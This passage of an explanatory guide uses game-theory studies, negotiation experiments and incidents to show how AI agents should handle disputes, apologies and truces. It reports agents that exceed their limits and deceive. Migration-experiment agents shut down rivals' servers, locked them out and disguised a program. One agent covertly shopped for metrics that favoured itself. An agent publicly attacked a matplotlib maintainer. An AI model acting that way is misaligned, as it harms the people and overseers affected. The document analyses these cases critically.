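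Revenge does not seem to explain the misdirected punishment. Agents that had just lost tokens were about as likely as others to punish in the next round, and in two of the three model sizes the pattern appeared in the first round, before any punishment had occurred. The agents may have punished whoever stood out. But the direction of the effect changed with model size, and its strength varied considerably with what the punishment was called. Teo treats the effect as a secondary result that needs repeating. Even the largest of these models is small and old by current standards.

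Models can also choose rewards. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, placed seven copies of a model in a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that allowed neither. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from the recipient.

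| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

Three OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering free-rode much more than the other models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues examined the agents' explanations and found that agents whose cooperation declined over the game were more likely to argue that contributing nothing was the rational choice. Every model rewarded more than it punished, the reverse of what people did. Some models reached human levels of cooperation with almost no punishment.

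Punishment also lowered the agents' earnings. Members start with 20 tokens and get 20 more for use in sanctions, so if they contribute *c* tokens each on average, they earn 40 + 0.6*c* a round before sanctions. Rewards only move tokens between members, but each punishment destroys 4. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens a round, but they ended up with 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. This comes from a single run, but it resembles the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, in which people's punishments used up the gains from extra cooperation.

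The reasoning models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025 and differ from the others in more than their reasoning, so we can't conclude that reasoning makes models selfish. Affonso compared three pairs of closely related models with and without extended reasoning, and the effect on cooperation varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time in both modes, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated slightly less when it reasoned, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated somewhat more than its ordinary model V3. After a defection, R1 cooperated 22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3.

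### Copies that defect together

The simultaneous defection by Anthropic's agents, mentioned earlier, sharply reduced their total rewards. One might have expected copies of the same model to do better than strangers, because each could reason that the other would probably make the same choice. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as likely outcomes, and mutual cooperation gives both a higher reward.

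When both players defect in the same round, each has wronged the other. The strategies in the previous section assume that only one player has done wrong, so they don't fit this case well. Two tit-for-tat players that defect in the same round will keep defecting, because each copies the other's last move. Win-stay lose-shift handles this case better, since both players switch to cooperating after earning 1 point.

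Anthropic reports the result in one sentence without figures, so it is hard to judge how general it is. By contrast, most of the 16 models that played against themselves in Affonso's data cooperated with their own copies at least as much as with other models. The two findings are compatible if the danger arises at particular moments. The Gemini 3 Pro agents cooperated in more than half of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, so they would also all have defected at once.

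### From games to disputes

Cooperating in a game is not good evidence that a model will behave well in a real dispute. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were the two most cooperative of the 25 models Affonso tested, but they were also the two models in Anthropic's migration experiment whose runs mostly ended by force or never settled. A player in the prisoner's dilemma sees exactly what its opponent did and can retaliate only by withholding a benefit. The migration agents had to guess who had interfered with their work and why, and they could retaliate with sabotage.

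Some results probably carry over. GPT-4 resumed cooperation when it learned that the other player could make mistakes, and the migration agents that made peace had usually realised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions. In both cases, the agents had an innocent explanation for the other side's behaviour before they reconciled. The damage that errors do to cooperation should carry over too, because it depends more on the logic of retaliation than on any particular model.

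A model may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma and recall the standard advice about it, but disputes at work will seldom look like a textbook game. When Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation, aggressive strategies took over more often for all four models in the equal population without errors. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 24%.

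The definition of a defection is the hardest thing to carry over from games. In a matrix game, the experimenter decides which move counts as one. Restoring one agent's work in the migration runs removed another's. Two agents could both have followed tit-for-tat and still fought, because each would have counted the other's repairs as defections.

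## Wording a complaint without provoking the other side

Two agents that each mistake the other's repairs for attacks could clear up the misunderstanding with a message. But a message can also make things worse if it accuses an agent that did nothing wrong or threatens one that was about to back down. An agent with a complaint should therefore be firm about what it wants and cautious in its claims about the other side. The evidence for this advice is less direct than a developer would like, since it comes from agents that bargained with each other, people in staged disputes and one well-documented public quarrel.

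### Harsh words and higher demands

Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, had two agents bargain over road space, one representing all the autonomous vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road and sent a message defending the claim. They reached a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each round of delay reduced the value of the outcome by 10%. If they had no deal after five rounds, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic. Both agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

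Of 1,080 negotiations, 750 ended in agreement and 330 broke down. The researchers used the same model to label the main attitude of each message, such as acknowledging the other side's point, dismissing it or pushing the other side to give way. They counted an escalation whenever an agent raised its claim after the other had dismissed or pushed it. Every breakdown contained at least one escalation, but only 20 of the agreements did.

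This is weaker evidence that harsh words wreck negotiations than it looks, because most of the agreements had no opportunity to escalate. An agent can raise its claim only from the second round on. Each round takes two turns, and the breakdowns all lasted five rounds, so they account for 3,300 of the study's 4,958 turns. The remaining 1,658 turns are spread over 750 agreements, so at most 79 of the agreements went past the first round. At least a quarter of the agreements that did go past it contained an escalation.

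A larger claim also makes a deal harder to reach, however it is worded. About 30% of negotiations ended in agreement when the researchers told both agents to be aggressive, compared with nearly all when they told both to be fair. But an aggressive agent asks for more as well as writing harsher messages, so negotiations with harsh messages would fail more often even if the wording had no effect. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to keep the claims the same and change only the messages.

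Whether the agents lowered their claims distinguished the outcomes better than their tone did. After one agent pushed, the other pushed back about equally often in negotiations that ended in agreement (43%) and in those that broke down (42%). But it lowered its claim more often in the agreements (52%) than in the breakdowns (24%). Some of this difference exists by definition, since claims have to come down before there can be a deal. Still, agents can evidently reach a deal while they are arguing.

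Careless wording can waste a concession, as one of the published transcripts shows. The agent for autonomous vehicles opened by claiming 85% of the road, and the agent for human drivers claimed 30%. In the next round, the first agent lowered its claim to 80% but wrote that its bid "remains at 0.80", as if it had not moved. The second agent complained in its private notes of a "repeated insistence on 0.80" and raised its own claim. It later dismissed another concession as a stalling tactic. Each time one agent lowered its claim by five points, the other raised its own by five, and they never reached a deal.

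If the agent for human drivers had kept to its opening claim of 30%, and the other agent had made the same concessions, their claims would have added up to 100% in the fourth round. After the discount for delay, its share would have been worth about 22% of the road instead of the 15% it got, and the other side would have lost nothing. An agent that offers something in a complaint should state the offer plainly, because the counterpart may not work it out.

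Polite wording is also weak evidence of goodwill. About 1,040 of the public messages mainly gave reasons for a claim, but in roughly 300 of these, the agent's private note for the same turn dismissed the other side or planned to pressure it. An agent that receives a courteous reply to its complaint should check whether the other agent has also restored the file.

### What an angry tone gains and costs

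Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, tested whether an angry agent gets more out of a counterpart, using agents that haggled over 350 real products. They prompted each buyer and seller to show one of five emotions, or gave it no emotion. They used five models, all much older than today's best. The table shows some of the results for buyers, in percent.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Seller's price cut per round | Discount in completed deals |
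|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| None | 15.3 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Happiness | 28.9 | 4.5 | 10.1 |

Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but the angry buyers hardly ever bought anything. When they did, they paid almost the full retail price.

However, the buyer decides whether to accept, and 87% of the negotiations with angry buyers ended in a rejection. The low deal rate therefore mostly shows that a model prompted to be angry walks away, and is weak evidence of how the other side reacts to anger. Half of the negotiations also gave the buyer a budget below the seller's minimum price, so they should have failed regardless of tone. Excluding them would at most double the deal rates. The price cuts appear to be averages of dollar amounts for goods costing between $6 and $12.5 million, so they mainly reflect the most expensive property.

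The results for angry sellers are a better guide to how a counterpart reacts, because the buyer makes the decision. Buyers with no assigned emotion reached a deal with 16.4% of neutral sellers but 7.6% of angry ones. Across all buyers, angry sellers completed 5.9% of negotiations at an average markup of 17.8% over cost, while neutral sellers completed 12.3% at an average markup of 12.8%.

A designer might be tempted to accept this trade for a sales agent that has one item to sell and an endless supply of buyers. The angry agent would need about 17 negotiations to make a sale, compared with 8 for the neutral one, but it would earn more from the sale. If the agent has enough stock for everyone and gets one chance with each customer, anger costs it money, because its average markup per negotiation, counting failures as zero, falls from about 1.6% of cost to 1.1%. To match the neutral agent,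 it would have to raise its markup on completed sales to about 27%. A designer who measures only the seller's concessions could also wrongly conclude that angry buyers are the best negotiators.

An aggrieved agent is in a weaker position than either kind of seller. If another agent has replaced its file, it can't turn to a different agent for an explanation, and it will probably have to work with this one again soon. Hale and Gratch noted that anger between people tends to backfire once somebody feels wronged.

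### Anger and compassion between people

*Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,025 staged disputes between pairs of people who exchanged messages online. The buyer was told that they had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong shirt, while the seller was told that nobody had ever advertised such a jersey. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the reviews and who should apologise, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 by doing well.

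The buyer and seller were acting on instructions that contradicted each other, as in Anthropic's migration experiment. In one exchange, the seller accused the buyer of lying, the buyer threatened to go to the authorities, and the seller walked out, even though each was sticking to the facts they had been given.

Nineteen percent of the disputes ended without a settlement, compared with 3% in a similar collection of ordinary negotiations. The failure rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes where people reported the most frustration, and 6% where they reported the least.

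Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the emotions in each message. Buyers started out angrier than sellers whether or not the dispute was settled. In unsettled disputes, sellers responded with anger and both sides grew angrier, while in settled ones, sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. Sellers who reached a settlement had also shown more compassion at the start, and their buyers tended to return it.

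These are only correlations, and a seller who has already decided to give a refund can easily be kind, so early compassion may be a sign of a coming settlement rather than its cause. The emotion ratings are also imperfect, though GPT-4o's anger ratings correlated fairly well (0.54) with the frustration that people reported.

It is unclear how far the pattern applies to agents. Anger can make a person stop listening, and a language model may have nothing comparable. But models learn from human writing, where accusations often draw angry replies, so they may reproduce the pattern. In the study by Luca and colleagues, angry sellers reached deals less often, which is consistent with this.

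The advice not to return anger is the easiest part to adopt, because an agent fully controls its own reply and loses nothing by keeping it calm. Compassion is harder to apply between agents. A person may be relieved that somebody understands their situation, but a general expression of sympathy gives another agent no information it can use. Mentioning the other agent's actual problem, such as a deadline or an instruction it has to follow, would be more useful. The evidence from people applies more directly when a person is likely to read the message, as developers often do when they check their agents' messages.

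### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent responded to a rejected contribution by publishing an attack on the person who had rejected it. This was not a dispute between two agents, and it is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. But the agent documented its reasoning, and both the target and the agent's operator later published their accounts.

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and volunteers review proposed changes to it. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets agents operate with little supervision. Willison (2026) describes how it proposed a small change to make the library faster, in response to a request that the project had labelled as a good first task. The agent measured a 36% speedup. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal because the task was for human contributors.

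Shambaugh had good reasons for turning down the change that the agent did not ask about. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. The project also required a human to be involved in every contribution. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected it whoever had written it.

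The agent's log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), records its response under the heading "Counterattack". The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25% speedup from him, and concluded that he was a hypocrite. It then published a post of about 1,100 words that attributed his decision to ego and insecurity, and linked to the post from the closed proposal. It listed "Fight back" as one of its lessons and an appeal to the other maintainers as a possible next step. It should have made that appeal before publishing anything.

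Shambaugh replied that the agent should have begun by asking for an explanation. The agent soon posted an apology, which Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves. In it, the agent called its response "personal and unfair" and accepted that it should have asked for clarification, but it left the original attack online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, and later retracted the article.

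The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running for six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as apologizing to Shambaugh if the experiment had harmed him.

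The operator also released the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to have strong opinions, call things out, refuse to stand down when it was right, and try to work things out alone before asking questions. The file prohibited being an "asshole" and didn't call for attacks on anyone, but an agent that wrongly believed it was right could have followed most of it and still started a fight.

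Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's activity supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any point, and nobody can verify the operator's story or the personality file. The operator claims not to know when the line about refusing to stand down entered the file, so the agent may have added it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) therefore describes the agent's role only as alleged.

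Whoever was behind it, the complaint was a poor way to get the code accepted. The agent could reasonably have asked why the project would not judge the change on its merits, and two sentences would have been enough. Instead, it wrote about Shambaugh's motives, which it had no way of knowing. It also addressed the public before replying to the person who could most easily have reopened the proposal. A short correction can settle a mistaken private complaint, but this one was public and had already persuaded strangers by the time the agent apologised.

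### One incident, two messages

Suppose that two agents work for different developers in the same codebase. At 11:30, a billing agent adds a function called format_invoice to a shared file, export.py. At 14:02, a change from a search agent's account replaces the file, and the function disappears. The billing agent needs it to send invoices at 18:00. It could write this:

> You deleted my work without even asking. You have been undermining the billing project all day, and the log proves it. Put everything back now or I will reverse every change you have made since this morning. I have already warned the other agents about you.

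Or it could write this:

> At 14:02, a change from your account replaced export.py. The new version does not include format_invoice, a function I added at 11:30. Three billing tests now fail, and I cannot send the invoices due at 18:00. I don't know whether you had seen the function or whether your task requires removing it. Please restore it by 16:00, or tell me what it conflicts with. If you need the new layout, I can move the function to a separate file. I have saved a copy and will not edit export.py before 16:00. If we have not settled this by then, I will ask both our developers to decide.

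The hostile message claims more than the billing agent knows. The log shows which account replaced the file, but not who was using the account or why. The threat covers a whole day's changes, most of which have nothing to do with the function. A search agent that took the threat seriously might well protect its own work first, perhaps by blocking the billing agent's access. The warning to the other agents spreads an accusation that nobody has checked, and Arslan's auditor showed how easily others can repeat one. The message also names neither the file nor the function, so even a search agent that wanted to help would have to guess what to put back.

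In the measured message, the billing agent begins with facts that the search agent can check in the file's history. It then describes the effect, which also shows why the matter is urgent. It admits what it does not know, so the search agent can explain itself without first having to deny an accusation. The request is specific and comes with an alternative, in case the search agent has an instruction it cannot ignore. The offer to move the function is a real concession, and the billing agent states it openly, unlike the road-sharing agent that disguised its own.

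The promise not to edit the file prevents the cycle of restoring and replacing seen in the migration runs. Because a copy is saved, the billing agent risks little by waiting. The deadline leaves the developers two hours before the invoices are due, and it works even if the search agent has shut down and never reads the message.

Stating a next step can sound like a threat. Zhou and colleagues define a threat as a warning that the sender will make things worse for the other side unless it gives way. Asking both developers to decide does not fit that definition, because they may well choose the search agent's version. The billing agent should still avoid wording that presents the referral as a punishment, such as saying it will "report" the search agent.

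The measured message is at least as strong as the hostile one, because both ask for the function back but only the measured one sets a deadline. It works only if the billing agent follows through and contacts the developers at 16:00. If nothing happens after the deadline, the other agent learns that it can safely ignore the next complaint.

None of these studies gave agents two complaints about the same incident that differed only in wording, so the claim that the measured version works better between agents is an inference. If it is wrong, the billing agent has at worst written a few more sentences and waited two hours with a backup ready.

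The search agent may still reply angrily, perhaps claiming that the billing agent broke its tests last week. The billing agent should stay calm, as the successful sellers did. It can offer to look at last week's tests separately and ask again whether format_invoice conflicts with anything in the new file.

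## Apologising, compensating and agreeing a truce

Suppose the search agent checks the history of export.py and finds that it deleted format_invoice by mistake. It can restore the function, and it will probably apologise too. The apology takes only a few words, and an agent that had deleted the function on purpose could send the same ones. The billing agent has to decide how much the apology should change its prediction of what the search agent will do next.

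### What makes an apology informative

Economists treat apologising as a signalling problem, in which one side knows something about itself that the other cannot observe. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) develops a model of this kind, and *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a firm and its customers. A customer who gets bad service does not know whether the firm is unreliable or was just unlucky. An apology can change the customer's mind only if reliable firms apologise more often than unreliable ones. If apologising is free, all firms apologise, and the apology carries no information.

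In the earlier example, one apparent defection left a 44% chance that the counterpart was hostile. An apology does not change that chance if friendly and hostile counterparts are equally likely to apologise. If apologising requires a sacrifice that every friendly counterpart will make but only one hostile counterpart in ten will, an apology lowers the chance to about 7%.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, worked out how expensive it has to be. Suppose that exploiting a partner once earns *e*, each round of cooperation earns *c*, and another round follows with probability *w*. An apology that costs *a* separates sincere from exploitative players if

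*e* < *a* < *cw*/(1 − *w*)

A player who exploited its partner on purpose will not give up more points in an apology than it gained. One who did so by accident and wants to keep the partner will give up anything up to the value of future cooperation. If exploitation earns 5 points, cooperation earns 3 and the chance of another round, *w*, is 3/4, future cooperation is worth 9 points, so the apologising player has to give up between 5 and 9. If *w* is 5/8 or less, no amount works, because even a sincere player would rather lose the partner than give up enough to prove its sincerity. This applies to an agent about to shut down for good.

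Ohtsubo and Watanabe then tested whether people care what a wrongdoer gives up to apologise. Students who imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed dictionary late found the apology more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch. Lunch benefits the victim, so in a second experiment the friend made a sacrifice that helped nobody, such as cancelling a shift at work to apologise sooner. The apology still seemed more sincere than one made without a sacrifice.

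In a third experiment, 42 students were told that a partner, who was fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and left them 200. They all received the same handwritten apology, but half believed that the partner had paid the experimenters 500 yen to send it. When given the chance to complain, 7 of the 21 students who thought the apology was free did so, compared with 1 of the 21 who thought the partner had paid.

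An apology can seem sincere without leading to forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi state their finding in the title of their paper, *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*. Ohtsubo and Watanabe point out that forgiveness also depends on what the victim could gain from the relationship and lose from another betrayal. The billing agent has a backup, so it can reasonably accept an apology from a search agent it hardly knows, even if the apology involved no sacrifice.

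Ho is more optimistic about free apologies, because they can still be informative if a false apology has consequences later. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that the victim can convincingly threaten those consequences while forgiving the first offence. They also report that an early version of Ho's experiment found that free apologies helped and that an apology's cost had no significant effect.

### Amends and promises

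Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, compared words alone with words plus an offer of compensation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Students played against a program they believed was a person. After 5 or 15 rounds the program stopped cooperating, and several rounds later it apologised and asked to start again. With some participants it also offered to let them exploit it for one round or two. In the last five rounds, participants cooperated an average of 2.16 times after words alone, 3.50 times after the one-round offer and 3.32 times after the two-round offer.

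So the amends mattered, but doubling them did not help, possibly because even the smaller offer was large. The program gave up 3.6 points it could have earned by cooperating in that round, whereas each round of exploitation had earned it only 0.4 points more than cooperation.

The wording of the offer also mattered. When the program asked "What will it take for you to cooperate again?", many participants ignored the question, and the group cooperated in about 1.9 of the last five rounds. Bottom and colleagues suspected that the question put the burden of repair on the victim, so they recruited 40 more people and changed the question to "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" This group cooperated in 3.85 of the last five rounds and asked for less than it had lost. An agent at fault can likewise offer to make amends and ask the other side what it should do.

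Halperin and colleagues tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had arrived unusually late. Over the next 12 weeks, customers who received only an apology took between 0.6% and 1.1% fewer rides than customers who received nothing, depending on the wording. A $5 coupon with no apology raised the number of rides by about 0.8%. Adding an apology to the coupon made little difference unless the apology promised better service, which seemed to cancel the coupon's benefit. Repeated apologies also did harm. Halperin and colleagues argue that this is because an apology implies a promise, and another late ride breaks it.

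These effects are small, and some are hard to distinguish from chance. But they agree with Szanton et al. (2025), who studied how people respond to apologies for prejudice and found that in some cases an apology added nothing once the offender had made reparation.

The theory is harder to apply to agents than to people because an agent compensates others with its principal's money or computing time. Compensation is therefore evidence of goodwill only if the agent takes the loss of those resources seriously.

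### Four models that apologised

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied when language models apologise and what they do afterwards. They tested Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each paired with a copy of itself. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got 10. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection, and one of these also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

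The researchers told the agents how the first round had ended instead of having them play it, so that every model faced all four possible outcomes equally often. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list. After seeing the other's message and reason, each agent chose its next move, and the trial ended.

The study covers 8,640 such games. In 480, the agents knew only the latest outcome. In 7,680, they also learned how an earlier round had ended and who had apologised after it. In the remaining 480, an agent that apologised could also offer compensation.

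GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Claude was less consistent. When it knew only the latest outcome, it apologised in 17 of 30 games after exploiting its counterpart and in 6 of 30 after being exploited. Under the same condition, Mistral apologised in all 60 games, including those where it had been exploited.

The next table shows how often, in percent, the agents cooperated after one of them apologised for a defection. It leaves out the games with compensation.

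| Model | Only the apologiser had defected: apologiser cooperates | Only the apologiser had defected: counterpart cooperates | Both had defected: apologiser cooperates | Both had defected: counterpart cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 49 | 50 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising for exploiting a counterpart, but their counterparts cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time, respectively. A cautious victim may still start cooperating again if the apologiser accepts one defection in return and keeps cooperating, as contrite tit-for-tat does. The trials ended too early to show whether the models would have done this.

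Mistral's apologies were poor predictors of its behaviour. After cooperating and being exploited, it apologised for something it had not done and then cooperated only about 20% of the time. In the 30 such games with no earlier history, both agents apologised and then defected. Defecting against an exploiter is ordinary tit-for-tat, but a counterpart would have been wrong to take the apology as an offer of peace.

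The reasons agents gave were no more reliable. When Claude had exploited its counterpart and said it was apologising to repair trust, both agents cooperated next in about 74% of games. When Mistral gave the same reason, the figure was about 23%.

Some broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The game called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing Option A. It then chose Option A as promised, which meant defecting. Ufeoshi and colleagues could not tell whether such messages were confused or meant to persuade. Either way, an agent that apologises should name the act it is promising, such as leaving export.py alone, because "cooperate" can mean different things to the two sides.

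### Why the correlations do not show that apologies work

After exploiting its counterpart, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. Its counterpart also cooperated more often after an apology, 76% of the time compared with 46%. The apologies may not have caused these differences.

However, Claude decided for itself when to apologise, and it may have apologised more often when it was already going to cooperate. The history the researchers supplied is another possible cause. After exploiting its counterpart, Claude apologised in about 70% of games if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but in only 23% if it alone had. The same history could have directly influenced the agents' next moves, and since both saw it, their cooperation would then have risen and fallen together.

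Results for the other models are inconclusive. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it had apologised (49%) than when it had not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every defection, so there are too few cases without an apology for comparison. To measure the effect of an apology, researchers would have to add or remove it at random and keep everything else the same. They would also need to pair different models, because a copy of the model that apologised may respond differently from another model.

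### Paying for a defection

In the games with compensation, an agent that apologised could take over some of its counterpart's penalty. Each agent's new penalty was its old one, plus what it offered, minus what the other offered. If an agent defected against a cooperator, its penalty was 0 and the counterpart's was 10. If it then offered 5 and the counterpart offered nothing, both ended up with 5. One Gemini agent did this, explaining "I am sharing the penalty equally", and both agents then cooperated.

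An equal split does not fully compensate the victim, even though it sounds fair. In the standard version, each agent would have had a penalty of 2 if both had cooperated. The defector gained 2 points by defecting, so a transfer of 2 is enough to cancel its gain. The victim lost 8, so full compensation takes a transfer of 8, which would leave the defector with a penalty of 8. The defection raised the total penalty from 4 to 10, and a transfer can only change who bears the extra 6 points. But in the version where mutual cooperation gives each agent a penalty of 5, a transfer of 5 puts both exactly where cooperation would have left them.

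All four models apologised every time they had exploited a counterpart in this experiment, but they differed in how often they paid.

| Model | Apologies with a payment, out of 30 | Average payment | Paid apologies after which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

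Gemini provides the best evidence that paying helps. It cooperated after all 30 of its apologies, and its counterpart cooperated after all 8 that came with a payment but only 4 of the 22 that didn't. Claude's results suggest the opposite, since both agents cooperated after 9 of its 16 apologies without payment, a much higher rate than after those with payment. Mistral paid every time and still defected next in 12 of 30 games, so its payments did not show whether its intentions were good.

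The payments also cost the agents less than it seems, because they changed the penalties that the agents saw before their next move but did not count towards any later score. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the theory that costly apologies are more honest.

### How truces formed in the migration runs

In Anthropic's migration experiment, some agents made peace after recognising that their instructions conflicted. Many of these removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. They apologised in text files or in commit messages, the notes that accompany changes to code. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had "behaved badly" by running a disguised background program.

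Unlike these written apologies, the clean-up required the agents to give something up. An agent that removes the program guarding its work lets its rivals overwrite that work. An agent that has locked the others out and then restores their access gives up a fight it had already won. The rivals can also check both steps for themselves. The clean-up is therefore the kind of costly signal that Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe, although Anthropic did not test whether the rivals responded to it or to the explanation.

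Several groups of Mythos 5 agents went further and settled the conflict with a contest. They built the application in each language, compared performance and let the winner have the codebase. This can end a fight quickly with a result everyone can check, but somebody has to choose what to measure. In one run, the Rust agent proposed "an objective, verifiable criterion" after noting privately that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust, and at one point in its reasoning it warned against being seen as "metric shopping".

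Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, abandoning their principals' instructions. At least two of the three principals were bound to be disappointed, but each assignment named a language, and Anthropic mentions no instruction to find the fastest one. A development team might prefer a slower language that all its members can read. The losing agents should have asked their principals what to do instead of accepting the result of a test that a rival had chosen.

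The Rust agent could have made the contest fairer by saying which result it expected. The others might then have asked for further tests, such as how easily a new developer could change the code. Better still, the principals could have chosen the tests before anyone measured anything.

### The parts of a sound truce

A sound truce has six parts. The agents stop the damage, undo what they can, disclose what they did, agree on a rule that everyone can check, tell their principals, and resume cooperation in small steps. An agent in the migration experiment could have begun one with a note like this:

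> My instructions are to migrate this backend to Rust. Your commits suggest that yours are to use Go and TypeScript, so we cannot all succeed. At 15:10 I stopped my two programs that were shutting down your servers. I have restored your accounts and the original Python backend. One of my programs had a name that made it look like the Go agent's work. I have saved copies of both programs and their logs in the shared incident folder. I will not deploy anything to the backend until a person has chosen a language, and you can check the server's log to see whether I keep to that. I have asked my user to decide. Please ask yours. If you need the backend for tests before then, I suggest we take turns, starting with ten minutes each.

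An agent that stops also has to shut down the programs it has left running, even those that only restore its own version. If every agent waits for the others to stop first, none will. An agent with a safe copy of its work can go first, because it mainly risks losing time.

The Rust agent undoes its damage by returning the accounts and the Python backend, which favours none of the three. It saves the programs and logs before removing anything, because a hasty clean-up could destroy evidence a person needs to work out what happened. If it has destroyed something it cannot restore, it should say so and ask its principal about compensation.

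Disclosure matters most for things the other agents could not have found out. Unless the Rust agent admits to the disguised program, the TypeScript agent may keep blaming the Go agent for it. An excuse is riskier than an admission. When the program in the experiment by Bottom and colleagues blamed the experimenter for its defection, many participants replied with disbelief, but none reacted as strongly when it admitted acting on purpose. Among participants who were offered open-ended amends, admitting intent also worked better than denying it if the relationship had been short, as relationships between agents often are.

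The note's rule covers a specific act, deploying to the backend, and a log that the agents do not write themselves can show whether anyone has broken it. A promise to respect one another's work would be much harder to check, because the agents disagreed from the start about whose work belonged on the server.

Telling the principals about a truce protects them from one that harms their interests. A pause is easy to reverse, so an agent can often agree to one by itself, but the principals should choose the language.

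Small steps limit what an agent can lose if the truce fails. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an agent that cheats on one step gains 2 points but, if cheating ends the cooperation, loses 2 points on every later step of the same size. It therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if at least one more step of that size is certain to follow. The most dangerous arrangement leaves the largest handover until last, because an agent could cooperate on all the small steps and then cheat on the large one.

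If one agent breaks the truce and apologises again, the others should give the second apology less weight than the first. They should keep their backups, withhold the next step and send the log to the person choosing the language.

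## Taking a dispute to a person, a mediator or an arbiter

Even when agents reach a sound truce, their principals make the final decision. An agent's claim belongs to its principal, just as a claim for goods damaged in delivery belongs to the company, not the employee who opened the box. The agent can protect the claim, but only the principal can give it up or decide to spend money pursuing it.

### What an agent may do alone

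*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, is a draft technical standard for disputes over work that agents do for one another. Under it, an agent can only flag a problem. The principal, or a delegate the principal has named in advance, such as a compliance team, decides whether to file a dispute.

For disputes in general, a sensible division looks like this:

| The agent can act alone | The agent needs approval |
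|---|---|
| Pause its own work on the disputed item | Abandon the task or accept a result that defeats its purpose |
| Save copies, logs and messages | Delete or overwrite anything it cannot restore |
| Withdraw help it never promised | Break a commitment to the counterpart |
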